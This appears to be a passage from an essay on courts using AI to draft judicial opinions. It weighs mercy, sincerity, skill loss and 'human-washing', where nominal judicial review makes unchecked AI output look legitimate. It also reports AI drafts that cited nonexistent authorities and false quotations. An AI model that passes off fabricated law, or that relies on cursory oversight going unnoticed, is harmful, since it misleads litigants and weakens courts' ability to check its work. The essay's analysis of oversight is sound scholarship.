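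McCormack's most serious point is about delay. She describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months and a defendant whose challenge to a conviction has waited two years because nobody has time to read it. A rule that every decision must have a judge's full attention doesn't help people whose cases get none. If AI drafts let judges reach those cases sooner, it would be hard to defend making judges write every word themselves. Requiring them to read what they sign is easier to justify, since McCormack herself says these people "need their judge to read their motion".

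### Mercy

Many people feel that a machine shouldn't judge because it can't care about anyone. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, says AI has no judgment, no empathy and "no moral compass", and concludes that applying the law to particular people at a particular moment is unavoidably human work. On that view, a judge delegates too much just by asking an AI which side has the stronger argument, which is the purpose of Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0.

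A related objection is that AI is too rigid to exercise discretion. Blake (2026), in *Don’t use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that a Quebec court raised this concern when it set aside an arbitration award. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) explains that the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities. GPT-5's uniform answers under South Dakota's flexible standard give this objection some support, although language models don't follow fixed rules in the way the phrase "programmed logic" suggests.

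Volokh answers such objections with his first principle, which is to consider the output and not the method. He would use a diagnostic program that reliably identifies diseases whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Similarly, if experienced evaluators found an AI's sentencing opinions as merciful as those of good judges, he would see no need to ask whether the AI felt anything.

This reply therefore works well for mercy. Courts could test for mercy by giving an AI cases in which the law allows leniency and comparing its decisions with those of respected judges. The war crimes experiment isn't such a test, because the defendant's remorse had no bearing on the legal question. An AI that ignored remorse there may still be able to recognize hardship when a statute requires it.

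But some people value mercy as an act, not only for its result. When a judge decides to give a defendant another chance, the defendant may learn that a member of the community has considered their life and partly forgiven them. A sentence reduction from a computer doesn't have that meaning, even if it's well calibrated. Volokh's principle isn't a full answer to this view, because people who hold it see the method as part of what the court provides. They needn't want the same from a court in a dispute between two insurance companies.

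Human review adds mercy only if the judge learns the facts that might call for it. Suppose a tenant tells the court that her rent assistance will arrive on Friday, and the law lets the judge delay the eviction for a week. If the AI's draft omits the assistance because it doesn't affect who wins, a judge who reads only the draft will sign the order as readily as the AI would have. In sentencing, custody and eviction cases, the judge therefore needs to hear from the person affected, or at least read what they wrote, before checking the draft.

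### Sincerity

Readers usually assume that the reasons in an opinion are the ones that led to the decision. With Judicial Staff Attorney 2.0, the reasons are instead the arguments that won a contest of persuasion, and no judge believed them, even if they are all sound.

Here too, Volokh would judge the opinion, not how the AI arrived at it. He insists that AI judges give reasons, and thinks they would need explanatory opinions even more than human judges do for people to trust them. The losing party and the public can use those reasons to examine the decision without knowing anyone's state of mind. A human judge, too, may choose a result on instinct and have a staff attorney find the arguments afterward.

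A judge who signs an AI-drafted opinion tells the parties that its reasons are the judge's own. That can be true even if someone else wrote the opinion, but not if the judge hasn't read it. A court that released unread AI opinions under a judge's name would be making a false statement in every case, including the cases the AI got right.

The court could fix this without restoring review by removing the judge's name and stating that an AI wrote the opinion and nobody checked it. Nobody would then be pretending to hold the reasons. Sincerity alone therefore requires honest labels, and review only where a judge signs. Few courts would want to issue such a label, which suggests that much of an opinion's authority comes from the signature. Current disclosure rules require much less. A California judge need only consider disclosing the use of AI, and the public cannot reliably tell a judge's own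 reasons from reasons the judge merely approved.

### Losing the ability to check

A judge who has written 300 opinions on late appeals knows which requirement people forget and which old case sounds helpful but isn't. A judge appointed after AI took over the drafting might approve 3,000 such opinions without ever having to work out the legal test from the cases. That judge may read each draft carefully and still not notice when one leaves out a requirement.

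This argument is partly about accuracy, but showing that the AI is accurate now doesn't refute it. The better the AI gets, the less practice judges have at finding its mistakes, and the less able they are to notice if a new version is worse. Courts also need people who can write the next test for the AI and recognize a good answer.

Mandatory review wouldn't necessarily keep judges from losing their skills. Reading a good draft is easier than writing one, and a judge who approves almost everything gets little practice at disagreeing. Judges, like staff attorneys, could stay in practice by writing some opinions without AI, including some that raise new legal questions. Quebec requires judges to write all their own reasons, which fully preserves the skill but gives up all the time AI drafting could save. If judges wrote one opinion in ten from scratch, the court would still save most of that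 time, though nobody has established how much practice is enough.

### Review that only reassures

The public may want a human judge even if the AI is as good. People who see a court as unfair may be less willing to accept its rulings, and trust in American courts is already low. McCormack cites a Gallup poll in which confidence in the judicial system fell to a record low of 35%.

In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision was made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than those by human judges. Adding a human with the final say eliminated this gap, even when the human barely scrutinized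 the recommendation.

Human review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A court that measured only average confidence might wrongly conclude that it had reassured everyone.

These experiments measured how fair people thought the decisions were, not how good they were. The participants also had less at stake than someone waiting to hear whether they will go to jail, and they read about an algorithm's recommendation rather than receiving a ten-page opinion that an AI wrote. Still, the main result weakens the hope that public pressure will make courts review drafts carefully. If people are about as satisfied with a glance as with a careful reading, a court can win their approval with a glance, which takes much less time.

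Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The danger also weakens a common argument for review, which is that keeping humans involved could overcome public hostility to AI judges, one of the practical objections Volokh lists. That argument is reasonable, but it only supports having a human present. A court needs another reason, such as accuracy or accountability, to justify the hours that careful reading takes.

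Nominal review can do harm even if the AI is as good as a judge. It doesn't catch errors, and by reassuring people, it can make those errors harder to find. The lawyers who found the first errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders were reading skeptically. A litigant who believes that a judge has already checked everything has less reason to look for a false quotation or pay for an appeal.

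Review can still be meaningful when it finds no errors. A judge may read 200 drafts closely and change none of them because the AI made no mistakes. Those litigants got what the court promised them: a person who considered the case, could have ruled the other way, and accepts the reasons. If another judge approves the same 200 drafts after reading only their first pages, the opinions are equally correct, but the court has deceived the litigants about how it decided their cases.

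A court can avoid the deception by describing its review accurately. It could publish how long judges typically spend on a draft, how often they change the result and what share of planted errors they catch. If the typical time is three minutes and the catch rate is 20%, the court shouldn't tell a tenant that a judge "reviewed" the eviction order without also telling her both numbers. Disclosure may not change many minds, since the amount of scrutiny mattered little in the experiments. But it would give her lawyer, a journalist or a legislator the figures they need to object.
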